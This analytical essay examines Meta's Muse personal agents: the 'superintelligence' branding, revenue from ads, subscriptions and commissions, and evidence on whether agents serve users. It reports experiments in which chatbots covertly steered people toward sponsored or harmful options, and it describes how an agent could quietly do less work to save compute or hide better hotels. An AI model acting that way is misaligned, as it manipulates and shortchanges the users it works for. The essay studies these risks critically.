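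Meta's larger version, Muse Wonder Full, had the best score of any model on one of the nine tests, which involves reasoning about long documents. Meta also reports that Wonder Full handles unfamiliar tasks better than one would predict from its results on the kinds of task Meta trained it for. This matters because the usual definitions of superintelligence require breadth, which most AI systems lack. But here Meta compared Wonder Full only with its own Muse Spark 1.3, not with people. If the strongest public models don't meet the broad definition, a model well behind them doesn't either.

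### Do errands need superintelligence?

Most of the tasks in Meta's announcements, such as planning a dinner party or selling a car, don't require superintelligence, because a competent human assistant can do them. On this view, the name is both inaccurate and irrelevant, because people want an agent that is reliable and cheap.

Meta's own models provide some evidence for this objection. Muse Ember, a small model, scores eight points below Muse Wonder on the whole index, but Artificial Analysis found that both scored about 68 per cent on AutomationBench-AA, one of the index's tests of knowledge work. Ember cost $0.14 per task across the index and Wonder cost $6.95, about 50 times as much. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that many tasks in the wider economy already can't justify the price of the most capable models. If the same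 is true of errands, Meta could offer a good agent free to a very large number of people without building anything close to superintelligence.

Even so, both of Meta's models failed almost a third of the tasks on that test, and the best model in October, from Google, failed 22 per cent. The tasks are probably harder than most household errands, but an assistant that got even one booking in ten wrong would be exhausting to use.

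People are also unlikely to use a personal agent only for errands. Someone who has let it lower a phone bill may next ask whether to sign a lease, and then whether a new symptom needs a doctor. A poor answer to those questions could do far more harm than a badly chosen restaurant, and more capable models seem to answer them better. Kan and colleagues include finance and law among the 11 fields in which they expect the strongest models to matter most. Meta tests Muse Wonder on legal, financial and health tasks, and gives understanding a lease as an example of its use. On the test of long documents that Meta leads, Muse Wonder Full scored 33 per cent and Muse Ember 22.8 per cent. The first Muse Spark beat its rivals on a difficult health benchmark with 42.8 per cent. Even the best models had plenty of room to improve on both tests, so they are not yet good enough for everything an ordinary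 person might ask.

But a higher overall score doesn't always mean safer advice. Artificial Analysis also tests models on factual questions they may be unable to answer. Out of every 100, Muse Ember answers about 21 correctly, declines 64 and gets roughly 15 wrong. GPT-6.2 Astra answers far more correctly, but when it doesn't have the answer it guesses 59 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for Ember. A person asking whether two medicines are safe together might prefer the model that guesses less. Avoiding guesses counts for only 5 per cent of the Intelligence Index, so buyers can't tell from a model's rank whether it tends to guess. Benchmarks also don't show whether people make better decisions with a capable model's help. Researchers have to test that in trials with real users.

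The objection is correct about most of what Muse does today, and the reply about the requests where a mistake would do the most harm, but neither justifies calling Muse superintelligence. A model that read leases as well as a good solicitor would still fall well short of that, though it would be valuable to millions of people.

### What the name does to buyers

A careful reader will notice the word "toward" in Meta's announcements, but other people may read the phrase less cautiously. In April, ARY News wrote that the first Muse Spark model "is the first step toward a personal superintelligence that understands your world". People have less reason to discount that claim when it comes from a news outlet than when it comes from an advertiser.

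Experiments suggest that such descriptions can affect how people judge the same product. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI* (2023), Pataranutaporn, Liu, Finn and colleagues had 310 people talk to a mental-health chatbot. They told some participants that it had caring motives, others that it was manipulative and the rest that it had no motives. People who expected a caring chatbot rated it as more trustworthy and more effective, although the researchers had changed only the description. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people relied more on numerical advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought the same advice came from a person.

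This extra trust can be fragile. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts, mistakes included, became less willing to use it, even when they had seen it do better than a human forecaster. The name "superintelligence" might therefore backfire on Meta the first time Muse books the wrong day. But people can only react to mistakes they notice, and a user who believes an agent is smarter than any person has little reason to check whether it missed a cheaper flight or a bad clause in a contract.

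None of these experiments tested the word "superintelligence", so the size of its effect is unknown. People may well treat it as advertising, as they do when a café claims to serve the world's best coffee.

Regulators make a similar distinction. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires companies to have evidence for objective claims before advertising them, but it generally allows vague boasts that no reasonable customer would take literally. Britain's advertising code has much the same rule. In 2024 the FTC took action against DoNotPay, which had promoted its service as "the world's first robot lawyer". The agency alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000.

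By that standard, the broadest use of the word is probably the safest for Meta. When the company says it is working "toward personal superintelligence", it describes an ambition that a regulator would struggle to prove false. Advertising Muse as a superintelligent lawyer would be a more modest claim but a riskier one, because someone could test the agent against real lawyers. Zuckerberg has so far used that phrase only in an essay about the future.

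## How do these products earn money, and can that bend their advice?

Most people use Muse for free, and Meta plans to earn money from the businesses that sell to them. It also sells subscriptions, and its advertising business pays for much of the development. Some of this income gives Meta a reason to recommend what pays best over what suits the user. Moving a user's choice towards what benefits the provider or a paying third party is called steering. In experiments, researchers told chatbots to promote certain products. The chatbots strongly influenced what people chose, and most people didn't notice. These experiments are evidence that steering would work, but they don't show whether Muse or its rivals do it.

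### Advertising

Meta made $63.1 billion from advertising in the third quarter of 2026 (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). Its total revenue was $64.6 billion (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*), so about 98 per cent came from ads.

Meta can raise this income by showing more ads or by charging more for each. Its finance chief, Susan Li, told investors in the *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) that revenue depends on how engaging the apps are and how well Meta makes money from that engagement. Meta showed 14 per cent more ads that quarter than a year earlier, partly because use of its apps rose, and the average price per ad rose 12 per cent. Together, these increases account for almost all of the 27 per cent growth in ad revenue.

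An assistant funded by advertising would earn more from long conversations than short ones, and more from topics close to a purchase. Someone who asks how to get wine out of a carpet and gets a good one-line answer sees little advertising, whereas carpet shops would pay to reach someone who spends 20 minutes comparing new carpets.

Muse had no ads when it launched, Axios reported. Meta AI, the company's older chatbot, has different terms. Since 16 December 2025 Meta has used people's conversations with Meta AI to personalise the posts and ads they see on its apps. For example, Meta said, someone who chats about hiking might later see ads for hiking boots. The company said it wouldn't use conversations about subjects such as health, religion or politics this way, and at first it left out the European Union, Britain and South Korea. The ads appear on Facebook or Instagram, so the policy doesn't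 have to change what Meta AI tells the user. But it makes knowing people's plans and interests more valuable to Meta, which gives the company a reason to build a chatbot that gets people to talk about them.

Meta has promised not to share Muse conversations with its ad systems. But in a September interview, translated in 虎嗅网's *扎克伯格谈Muse* (2026), Zuckerberg said it was too early to tell whether the two products would merge. If they did, Meta would have to choose which terms to keep.

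In his August essay, Zuckerberg promises free agents but doesn't discuss whether ads might help pay for them. The trade publication PPC Land searched the essay's 6,542 words and found no mention of advertising, subscriptions or profit.

### Subscriptions

Muse's two paid tiers cost $20 and $100 a month, and Alexandr Wang told Axios that they help pay for heavy users' computing. In the September interview, Zuckerberg said the free allowance was 100 million tokens a week. Tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. An agent uses them quickly because its software may resend the same notes and web pages to the model at each step of a task.

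Subscriptions seem least likely to bias an agent's advice, because the user pays and can stop paying. The company needs renewals, so it usually has to keep customers satisfied. But when computing is expensive, it earns the most from subscribers who renew every month and rarely use the agent. If each task costs the company 50 cents, it makes $15 a month from a subscriber on a $20 plan who sets ten tasks, and loses $10 on one who sets 60.

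Gyms have long profited from such customers. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), DellaVigna and Malmendier found that members on a flat monthly contract paid more than $17 per visit on average, although they could have bought a $10-per-visit pass. By contrast, Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was losing money on its $200-a-month plan because people used it much more than expected.

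Meta could face the same problem. Muse Wonder cost $6.95 per task on the Artificial Analysis tests, so three tasks would use up a $20 subscription. The same $20 would cover more than 140 tasks with Muse Ember, at 14 cents each. These figures come from hard tests and reflect the price of using the models, which may be well above what Meta spends to run them.

This gives the company a reason to do less work than the user would want. An agent can save computing by comparing four flights instead of 40, using a weaker model or accepting the first quote for car insurance, and the user is unlikely to notice. The advice is worse even though no third party has paid to influence it.

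The same pressure can also produce real improvements. 字母榜's *Muse刚火，小扎就催它挣钱了* (2026), a Chinese article on Meta's October results, reports that the company aims to make its computing more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, partly by using smaller models that nearly match Muse Wonder. When an analyst asked what each user costs, Li had no figure to share. Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether an answer cost less because the model was better or because it searched less.

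### Commissions

On 21 October 2026 Zuckerberg told investors that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. Meta usually builds a large audience for a new product before it tries to make much money from it, but he said it would start "somewhat sooner" with Muse (Sunny K S, *Meta's Muse AI*). His reasons were the cost of computing and the amount of shopping people were already doing through the agent.

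About a quarter of Muse's more than 10 million account holders used it each day. Shopping was the most common use, and the average purchase, including travel, was over $200. Meta had to ask Stripe to raise credit limits in the first week.

Osmonbekov quotes Zuckerberg as saying that Meta earns "several hundreds of dollars annually" from each American user of its apps and that Muse should reach "an even higher level over time". *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* (Bell, 2026) also highlights this forecast. A person on the $20 monthly plan already pays $240 a year, but Meta wants most people to use Muse for free, so most of the money would have to come from businesses.

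In September he said the fee would be a very small share of each transaction. At 3 per cent, a user would have to spend $10,000 a year through Muse for Meta to earn $300. That is about one $200 purchase a week. At 10 per cent, 15 such purchases a year would be enough, but few shops would consider that fee very small. To earn $300 per user, Meta would therefore need Muse to handle a large part of a household's spending, a higher fee, or another source of revenue.

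Under a commission, a company earns money when a user completes a purchase. When someone asks Muse whether to replace a noisy dishwasher, Meta earns a fee if they buy a new one, whether or not they needed it, and nothing if they just clean the filter. If the fee is a percentage, it rises with the price of the machine. If only some shops pay commission, Meta also earns more when the user buys from one of them.

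Meta says eligible purchases through Stripe's Link service come with free cover for lost or damaged items, price drops and returns. This helps people who realise they chose badly, but not those who never learn that a better product existed.

Muse may also give an incomplete view of the market for reasons other than fees. 字母榜 reports that Amazon has blocked Muse from shopping on its customers' behalf, saying that Meta hadn't obtained permission and raising concerns about how it handles login details. Meta has arranged shopping connections with Walmart, Best Buy and Sephora. An agent may favour those shops because it is likely to complete purchases there more smoothly.

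### What a fee can do to a hotel booking

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a room and two hotels are available. Hotel A is worth 100 to the user, counting price, location and everything else they care about, and it pays the agent's provider nothing. Hotel B is worth 94 to the user and pays the provider a fee of 8. An agent that works only for the user would book Hotel A.

Now suppose the agent adds the fee to the fit. Hotel A scores 100 + 0 = 100 and hotel B scores 94 + 8 = 102, so the agent books B. The provider gains 8 and the user loses 6. The user probably has a pleasant stay and, having never seen hotel A, may even give the agent five stars.

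The result depends on the weight *w* that the agent gives the fee. Hotel B scores 94 + 8*w*, which exceeds 100 when *w* is greater than 0.75.

| Weight on the fee | Score of A | Score of B | Hotel booked | User's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 94 | A | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 98 | A | 0 |
| 1 | 100 | 102 | B | 6 |

By the same arithmetic, an agent with a weight of 1 will never book a hotel that is more than 8 points worse for the user, because the fee can't make up the difference. Small fees can therefore change only close decisions, which are also the hardest for a user to check. Larger fees raise the limit. A hotel worth 75 that paid 30 would score 105 and beat both A and B. Hotels competing on fees may also raise their room prices to cover them, so even guests who book without an agent would pay more.

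A company can bias its agent's advice without anyone deciding to cheat. It could run an A/B test on two versions of the agent, one of which happens to list partner hotels first. That version earns more, and satisfaction scores stay the same because users don't know about the hotels they weren't shown. The team releases it without having measured the 6 points.

A fee doesn't have to produce this result. If every hotel paid 8, the scores would be 108 and 102, and the agent would book A. If only B paid, the provider could give the user 7 of the 8. Hotel B would then be worth 101 to the user, and both the user and the provider would do better than with hotel A. Cashback websites work roughly this way.

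Hotel-booking sites have let commissions affect their rankings for years. In 2019 Booking.com, Expedia and four other sites promised Britain's competition regulator that they would tell customers when a hotel's commission affects its place in the results. Human agents respond to commissions too. Barwick, Pathak and Wong (2017), in *Conflicts of Interest and Steering in Residential Brokerage*, studied home sales in Massachusetts, where the seller's side offered a commission to the buyer's agent. Homes that offered lower commissions were 5 per cent less likely to sell and took 12 per cent longer to sell, which the economists attributed largely to agents steering buyers elsewhere.

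### Payment by results

In July 2026, before Muse came out, Zuckerberg described how Meta would earn money from its agents. Some would charge a subscription and others would charge by volume. According to Meta's transcript, he also expected more of them to become "like our ad systems where businesses only pay us when we achieve results". For example, a business could pay a commission on a sale, or a fee for a booked appointment, a completed application or a new subscriber.

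Payment by results removes some of the waste in advertising. A company that earns money only when someone buys a suitcase has no reason to keep that person talking after the sale. But the business that pays also decides what counts as a result, and a suitcase shop will count a sale even if the suitcase breaks on the customer's first trip. Cancelling the fee for returned goods would bring the shop's definition closer to what the customer wants, but only partly, because people keep many things they regret buying.

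Sunny K S points out that merchants will need to know whether Muse has brought them extra business. If a user says "order my usual coffee from the shop on the corner", the shop pays a fee for a sale it would have made anyway.

Meta may also supply the seller's agent. By July, more than a million businesses were using its business agents each week to talk to customers or complete sales. Movida, a large Brazilian car-rental company, uses one to guide customers from choosing a vehicle to paying for it. Meta says that in one month Movida's daily bookings through WhatsApp were 44 per cent higher than a year earlier, and that the agent handled 85 per cent of conversations without a person. There was no comparison group, so other changes in the business may explain part of the increase.

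Zuckerberg expects personal agents to deal with business agents instead of visiting websites. Meta is developing a standard for this, the Personal Agent Protocol, with partners including Shopify and Walmart. When someone uses Muse to get a hire car price from a Meta-built agent, Meta runs both sides of the negotiation and expects one side to pay it when they agree. Estate agents who represent both buyer and seller have a similar conflict of interest, and some American states forbid such dual representation.

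The two agents may not be equally capable either. In July Zuckerberg said that payment by results would eventually let Meta auction its computing power, much as advertisers already bid for ad space. A car-rental company could then buy a more capable agent than the one its customer uses for free. He also told investors that Meta wasn't trying to maximise sales in the near term and cared more about results, by which he meant results for the companies that pay. He may be sincere, and the approach is probably good business.

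### ChatGPT with ads, Claude without

In 2024 OpenAI's Sam Altman called advertising a last resort and said the combination of ads and AI unsettled him. In August 2025 the company wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that it didn't measure success by time spent or clicks and cared more about whether people left having done what they came to do. It announced an ad test on 16 January 2026 and began it on 9 February with US adults on the free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan. OpenAI kept ads out of its more expensive plans.

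OpenAI set out several safeguards. Labelled ads appear below the answer and do not influence what ChatGPT says. The company doesn't show advertisers people's conversations or sell them the data. It also doesn't place ads near sensitive subjects such as health or politics, or show ads to users it believes are under 18. People can turn off personalisation. OpenAI repeated that it does not optimise for time spent.

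Separating ads from answers addresses the hotel problem, provided OpenAI keeps to it, because a hotel can then buy the space under the recommendation but not the recommendation itself. The promise about time is harder to interpret. OpenAI said in a 2025 post that it also looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because return visits suggest that ChatGPT is useful, but those visits also give OpenAI more chances to show ads.

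OpenAI had already tried commissions. In September 2025 it launched Instant Checkout, which let people buy products inside ChatGPT while the seller paid a small fee. The company said the fee didn't affect which products ChatGPT showed. But when several shops sold the same product, ChatGPT ranked them partly by whether they offered Instant Checkout. That is reasonable because a quick purchase is convenient for the user, but it also helped the sellers that had agreed to pay.

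Anthropic, by contrast, said in *Claude is a space to think* (4 February 2026) that Claude would remain free of ads and that advertisers would not influence its answers. The company earns its money from business contracts and subscriptions. It argued that when a user mentions trouble sleeping, an assistant without ads can explore causes such as stress, habits or bedroom conditions, while a company that sells ads has a reason to use the conversation to sell something. It also argued that even ads clearly separated from Claude's answers would create an incentive to increase engagement. Anthropic still wants Claude to make purchases when users ask, and it said it would explain its reasons if it changed the no-ads policy.

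Anthropic promoted this decision with Super Bowl commercials that mocked chatbots for slipping sales pitches into personal advice. Altman called the commercials dishonest because OpenAI had said it wouldn't run the kind of ads they depicted. He also argued that ads let OpenAI serve people who can't afford a subscription. This is the best case for advertising in assistants, and it applies to Meta too. Someone with no money to spare may be better off with a capable assistant that shows ads than with a weak one or none. But this doesn't justify letting payments change the answer, only showing labelled ads next to it.

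### Do people notice when a chatbot is selling?

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports the largest of the recent experiments. Across two studies, 2,012 people chose an e-book to receive, using either an ordinary search page or a chatbot built on one of five leading models. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Of the people using the search page, which gave sponsored books better positions, 22.4 per cent chose one, compared with 61.2 per cent of those using a chatbot that tried to persuade them.

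Since a fifth of the books were sponsored, people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored one about 20 per cent of the time. Giving those books better positions on the search page therefore had little effect, while the chatbot nearly tripled the share. Most people didn't notice the promotion, and when the researchers told the model to hide it, fewer than 10 per cent noticed it. A "Sponsored" label didn't significantly change how often people followed the chatbot's suggestion.

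People may also like an answer better when it contains a hidden ad. In *Ads that Talk Back*, Tang, Sun, Curran and colleagues (2025) gave 179 people a chatbot with no ads, one with unlabelled personalised ads worked into its answers, or one with those ads labelled. Participants struggled to spot the ads and rated answers with unlabelled ads more highly. Once they learned about the ads, they found them manipulative and intrusive and trusted the chatbot less. A company that relied on ratings alone would have concluded that the hidden ads were an improvement.

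Neither experiment shows that people ended up with something worse, because a sponsored book can be good. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing this. Its 233 participants discussed scenarios in which some options were plainly worse for them, with either a neutral assistant or one that had a hidden goal. In financial decisions, 35.8 per cent of people who talked to the neutral assistant moved towards a harmful option, compared with 62.3 per cent of those whose assistant had a hidden goal. A third assistant, which also had a list of psychological tactics, was no more persuasive than the second, so current models apparently don't need special training in persuasion to be persuasive.

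These studies depend on a model that will follow a company's instructions against the user's interests. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models for this behaviour without human participants, and most showed it in at least some situations. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product 83 per cent of the time, even though it cost almost twice as much as the alternative. GPT-5.1 interrupted a purchase to bring up a sponsored option 94 per cent of the time. Newer models have replaced both and may behave differently, but a provider that wanted this behaviour could presumably train for it.

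The experiments probably overstate the effect of a real product in some respects. People met the chatbot once, had little reason to care which e-book they got and couldn't compare experiences with other customers. Someone choosing a mortgage would look harder. The researchers also told their models to sell, while OpenAI says it keeps ads away from its model's answers. But the experiments may also understate the effect, because participants read the arguments and made the choice themselves. A personal agent can steer a user without persuading them, by leaving out hotel A and asking only for approval to book hotel B.

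### Disclosure, competition and reputation

Defenders of these business models can reply that companies already have good reasons not to steer people. They have to disclose ads, they have competitors, and people have little reason to use an agent they don't trust.

Disclosure looks like the weakest of these protections, at least in the form of a label. Salvi and colleagues found that the word "Sponsored" changed few choices. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from human advisers, some of whom earned more when the estimate was too high. People who were told about this conflict of interest did not discount the advice enough, and the advisers exaggerated more when it was disclosed.

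A more useful disclosure would describe the alternative so that the user can decide, for example "Hotel A is nearer and costs $6 less, but doesn't pay us a fee." If the agent says only "Hotel B pays us a fee," the user has to guess what that means. An agent could easily add the fuller disclosure to its request for approval, although a company that earned money from steering users would have little reason to include it.

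Competition may correct biased advice better among agents than among human advisers, because a second opinion is so easy to get. A person who has used Muse to choose a hotel can ask ChatGPT or Gemini the same question and see hotel A within a minute. Journalists and rival companies can do this thousands of times and publish the results. But few people will check every booking, and a rival agent that has less information about the user may recommend something different for reasons unrelated to commissions. If the other agents also take commissions from hotel B, they may all recommend it.

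Some evidence suggests that reputation matters. In December 2025 ChatGPT users, some of them paying subscribers, complained about suggestions for shopping and fitness apps that looked like ads. OpenAI said they weren't ads, but admitted it had handled them badly and switched them off. Perplexity, an AI search company that had sold ads since 2024, was phasing them out by early 2026 because it feared they would make people doubt its answers. Anthropic evidently thinks that having no ads will win it customers.

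In each of these cases the company worried about something users could see, but a steered hotel booking is harder to see. Suppose a user is worth $300 a year to the provider and hotel B pays an $8 fee. Counting only one year's income, steering the booking is profitable if fewer than about 3 in 100 users notice and leave (8 ÷ 300 ≈ 0.027). If the provider expects to keep the user for five years, the threshold falls to about 1 in 200. When the chatbot in the book experiment hid its intentions, fewer than 1 in 10 people noticed, and not everyone who notices would leave.

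A large company has more to fear from being exposed once than from thousands of customers who each lose $6. If an investigation drove away one in 20 of Muse's 10 million users, Meta would lose $150 million a year at the same $300 each, as much as the fees from almost 19 million such bookings. How far this protects users depends on whether anyone can investigate. Researchers could give an agent the same request many times and count how often it chose sellers that pay, but they would need to know which sellers pay. A legal duty of loyalty would also give companies a reason to keep records that an investigator could check.

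## Why might a product that people choose still fail to serve them?

People can freely choose a personal agent, use it every day and still get much less from it than they could. Their choices are good evidence about results they can see, such as whether the agent booked the right table, but poor evidence about whether it failed to show them a better hotel or whether they later regretted an evening spent chatting with it. This matters because Mark Zuckerberg, in arguing that personal agents are safe, treats wide adoption as proof that they serve their users.

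### The argument from adoption

In Meta's August essay, Zuckerberg argues that people won't adopt agents they don't trust with sensitive details and tasks, and that they won't trust agents that act against their interests. He concludes that if billions of people use and scrutinise personal agents, "we will have solved alignment to individuals' interests". He adds that this is true "by definition".

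The argument has merit. Someone who lets software read their email and pay with their card is taking a bigger risk than someone who scrolls through a feed, and a few public disasters could quickly drive users away. No company can work out on its own what is good for billions of different people, and their willingness to keep using an agent is at least a test whose result the company doesn't decide. Zuckerberg's argument also requires people to scrutinise their agents, so it doesn't count sign-ups by people who give them little thought.

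On 15 September, a week after Muse came out, Zuckerberg made a more modest version of the argument. *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes him as saying that laboratories have a "strong natural incentive" to align their models, because people won't want agents that don't do what they ask. He pointed out that Meta had delayed Muse over safety and security concerns without waiting for others to do the same. *'Trust & Alignment Are Quickly Becoming The Most Important Capabilities'* (Kanchwala) reports that he also mentioned the liability companies face if their systems cause harm.

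Few people would dispute that the incentive exists. Restaurants also have a strong incentive not to poison their customers, but cities still inspect their kitchens. The August version makes a much stronger claim, because its argument goes from adoption to trust and then to the user's interests, and both steps have to hold almost without exception.

### Do people avoid what they distrust?

Surveys suggest that many people use AI without trusting it much. In Census Bureau data from June 2025, 35 per cent of American adults said someone in their household had used AI to find information, but only 14 per cent trusted that information (USAFacts, *How many Americans are using AI — and how?*, 2026). *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 65 per cent of American adults had used a language model in the week before a May 2026 survey, up from 52 per cent in early 2025. Of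 these users, 39 per cent said they were becoming too dependent on the models for answers, and 22 per cent had felt manipulated. Most also described benefits, such as learning something new, so they may reasonably have decided that the product was worth its faults.

Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) found that many Americans use AI regularly, including for questions about health and budgeting, even though AI companies are widely disliked. ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026) also describes scepticism alongside growing use for health information. Zuckerberg could reply that asking a chatbot a question takes little trust, since people can check the answer or ignore it, but some of these questions are about sensitive subjects.

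The evidence on agents that spend money is less clear. *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026) reports that when Muse came out, most consumers said they didn't trust AI enough to let it spend their money. Two weeks later, *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit, as AI commerce starts* (CBS News) reports, Muse was at the top of the App Store. The consumers who distrust AI and the people who downloaded Muse could easily be different people. Ten million accounts amount to less than 3 per cent of the population of the United States and Canada, so an app can top the charts while most people stay away. Distrust probably keeps some people from letting an agent use their cards, as Zuckerberg's first premise predicts. Others use an agent they only half trust because it saves them an hour.

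His second premise, that people won't trust an agent that works against them, assumes they can tell when it does. Tech Policy Press' *When an AI Manifesto Runs Into Reality* argues that the public should not trust an assistant that advertisers can pay to steer them. That may be right, but the argument from adoption works only if people actually withhold their trust, and they have no reason to do so if they don't know about the payment. A company can also change an agent after people have adopted it. If it adds fees or ads, the earlier sign-ups are evidence only about the product before the change.

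### What a choice can reveal

Economists use the term "revealed preference" for inferring what people prefer from what they choose. If someone orders tea when coffee costs the same, they presumably prefer tea. The inference works well for tea because the drinker can taste it, has little reason to regret it and can order coffee tomorrow. Each of these conditions can fail for an agent's users.

A product that people choose can still fail them if they can't judge its results. Economists use the term "credence goods" for services whose quality a customer can't judge even afterwards. Car repair is the standard example, because a driver whose car runs again doesn't know whether it needed the new part. Much of an AI agent's advice is similarly hard to judge. Even billions of users can miss an agent's bias towards hotels that pay commission, because each person sees only their own bookings and the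 bias shows up only when someone compares thousands of them.

Users also need to be able to leave easily. A user who moves from Muse to dots has to reconnect their accounts, set new permissions and wait for the new agent to learn what the old one knew. Suppose this takes an evening that the user values at $60, and the new agent would be worth $3 a month more to them. They would need 20 months to make up for the lost evening, so someone who expects to change agents again within a year is right to stay with the worse one. An agent's memory makes it more useful but also harder to leave. People also stay with some products mainly because everyone they know is there.

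Finally, people have to act on their considered preferences (what they want on reflection) rather than on impulse. Most people know from experience that they sometimes don't, and researchers have modeled what happens to a company that doesn't account for this.

### The bowl of crisps

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) begins with a party guest who has absent-mindedly eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato crisps. A kind host, who can see only how much the guest has eaten, might refill the bowl. But the guest may be hoping that the host will take it away, though they would have been happy with more salad.

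Like this host, the online platform in the model wants its users to be happy but can observe only their behaviour. Each user has two selves, one reflective and one impulsive, and goes through posts or videos one at a time.

Each item is worth *v* on average to the reflective self until it has had enough, and nothing after that. Each item also takes time that would have been worth *W* elsewhere. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability *q*, so it wants 1/(1 − *q*) items on average.

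The impulsive self acts faster. After each item, it takes another one with probability *p*, whatever the reflective self wants. The researchers call *p* "moreishness". The reflective self can leave only when the impulse doesn't strike, so after it has had enough, the user goes through another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average. Each of these costs *W* and gives nothing back. This leads to two formulas:

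Items per visit = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

Net value of a visit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The reflective self decides whether to visit at all. If it expects the net value to be negative, it stays away.

Suppose each item is worth 3, time elsewhere is worth 1, and *q* is 0.5, so the user wants two items. The table shows what happens as the platform increases only the moreishness of its content.

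| Moreishness (*p*) | Items per visit | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (stays away) | 0 |

As *p* rises from 0 to 0.8, engagement triples while the value of a visit falls to zero. The platform sees only engagement, shown in the middle column, so the change looks like a success. If moreishness rises slightly further, the user quits "cold turkey", even though engagement had been rising until then. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the level that maximises engagement always leaves the user with a net value of zero.

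Content that is hard to put down is often more enjoyable too, so moreishness isn't always bad. If raising *p* from 0 to 0.5 also made each item worth 4, the visit would be worth 5, which is more than it was worth when *p* was 0. Raising *p* much further would eventually erase that gain.

Engagement can also mislead a platform when nobody acts on impulse (*p* = 0). Suppose one design gives people what they came for in two items worth 3 each, for a net value of 4, while another spreads the same help over four items worth 1.5 each, for a net value of 2. The second design gets twice the engagement but provides half the value. The paper's example is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. An assistant that asks three unnecessary questions before it answers has the same fault. Its users put up with the questions because they need the answer, not because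 they are weak-willed.

Engagement is a good guide to what serves users when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. If moreishness, *p*, never exceeds 0.05, the value of an item stays within 0.1 of 3, and the best design holds people for two items, then choosing the most engaging design reduces the user's benefit by at most about 0.6 out of roughly 4. An agent that runs errands probably meets the first condition, because booking one flight rarely makes people want to book another, but chat and unprompted suggestions may not. The second condition is harder to meet, since an agent's jobs can save anywhere from a minute to a week.

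The model supports part of Zuckerberg's argument. The reflective self decides whether to visit and forecasts correctly, so nobody in the model is worse off on average than without the product. If people freely choose an agent, that would therefore show that it is better than nothing. But the user keeps coming whether a visit is worth 4 or 1, so adoption can't show that the agent is close to as good as it could be. The protection against being worse off also depends on an accurate forecast. Someone who underestimated the pull at *p* = 0.9 would keep visiting and lose 5 each time.

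Kleinberg and colleagues leave out profit on purpose, to show that good intentions aren't enough. They also leave out how past use can change what a person wants later, which matters in addiction. They suggest that platforms ask users in surveys how long they had wanted to stay. At *p* = 0.8, people would report wanting two items and having six. Surveys produce far less data than logs, but a company could use them to learn when to stop relying on the logs.

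### Rewarding what is easy to count

A company that ran such surveys would still have to get its staff to act on them. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why this is difficult when other parts of the job are easier to measure. Their examples include proposals to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests didn't measure. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina was caught giving pupils the answers to a state test to improve her performance rating.

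In the economists' model, a worker has several tasks and finds an extra hour of effort equally hard whichever task it goes to. A bonus for one task therefore draws hours away from the others. Factory workers paid per piece may make more pieces of lower quality or, if someone checks the quality, wear out the shared machines. The harder one task is to measure, the weaker the reward should be for any other task that competes with it for the worker's attention. In some cases the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus, even when the employer can measure part of the work well.

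It is easier to measure how many purchases a personal agent completes than whether the user needed to buy anything. A team with a bonus for purchases will improve the checkout and has little reason to develop an agent that suggests cleaning the dishwasher's filter instead of buying a new dishwasher. This can happen even if nobody on the team wishes the user harm. Developers can create a similar problem when they train a language model on people's approval of its answers.

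Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving one person the tasks that are easy to measure and another person the rest. Meta could pay one team based on how much faster and more reliable it makes Muse's bookings, and make a second team, on fixed salaries, responsible for the quality of Muse's advice, with the power to block a release. This might help within the company, but investors would still reward Meta for revenue.

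### When a higher score means a worse product

A simple calculation shows how much a flawed score can harm users. Suppose a company tests many designs for an agent and scores each by how much people use it. The score is *S* = *V* + *H*, where *V* is value to the user and *H* is pull, which raises use without adding value, for example through notifications that play on people's worries. Across the designs, *V* and *H* vary independently, and each follows a bell curve with a mean of zero, which represents the average design. Each unit of pull lowers the user's welfare by *c* through lost time or regret, so welfare is *V* − *cH*.

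The company sees only *S*, so it has to guess how much of a high score comes from value. On average, each part contributes in proportion to its variance, the square of its standard deviation:

Expected value = *S* × var *V*/(var *V* + var *H*)

Expected pull = *S* × var *H*/(var *V* + var *H*)

Subtracting *c* times the pull from the value gives:

Expected welfare = *S*(var *V* − *c* var *H*)/(var *V* + var *H*)

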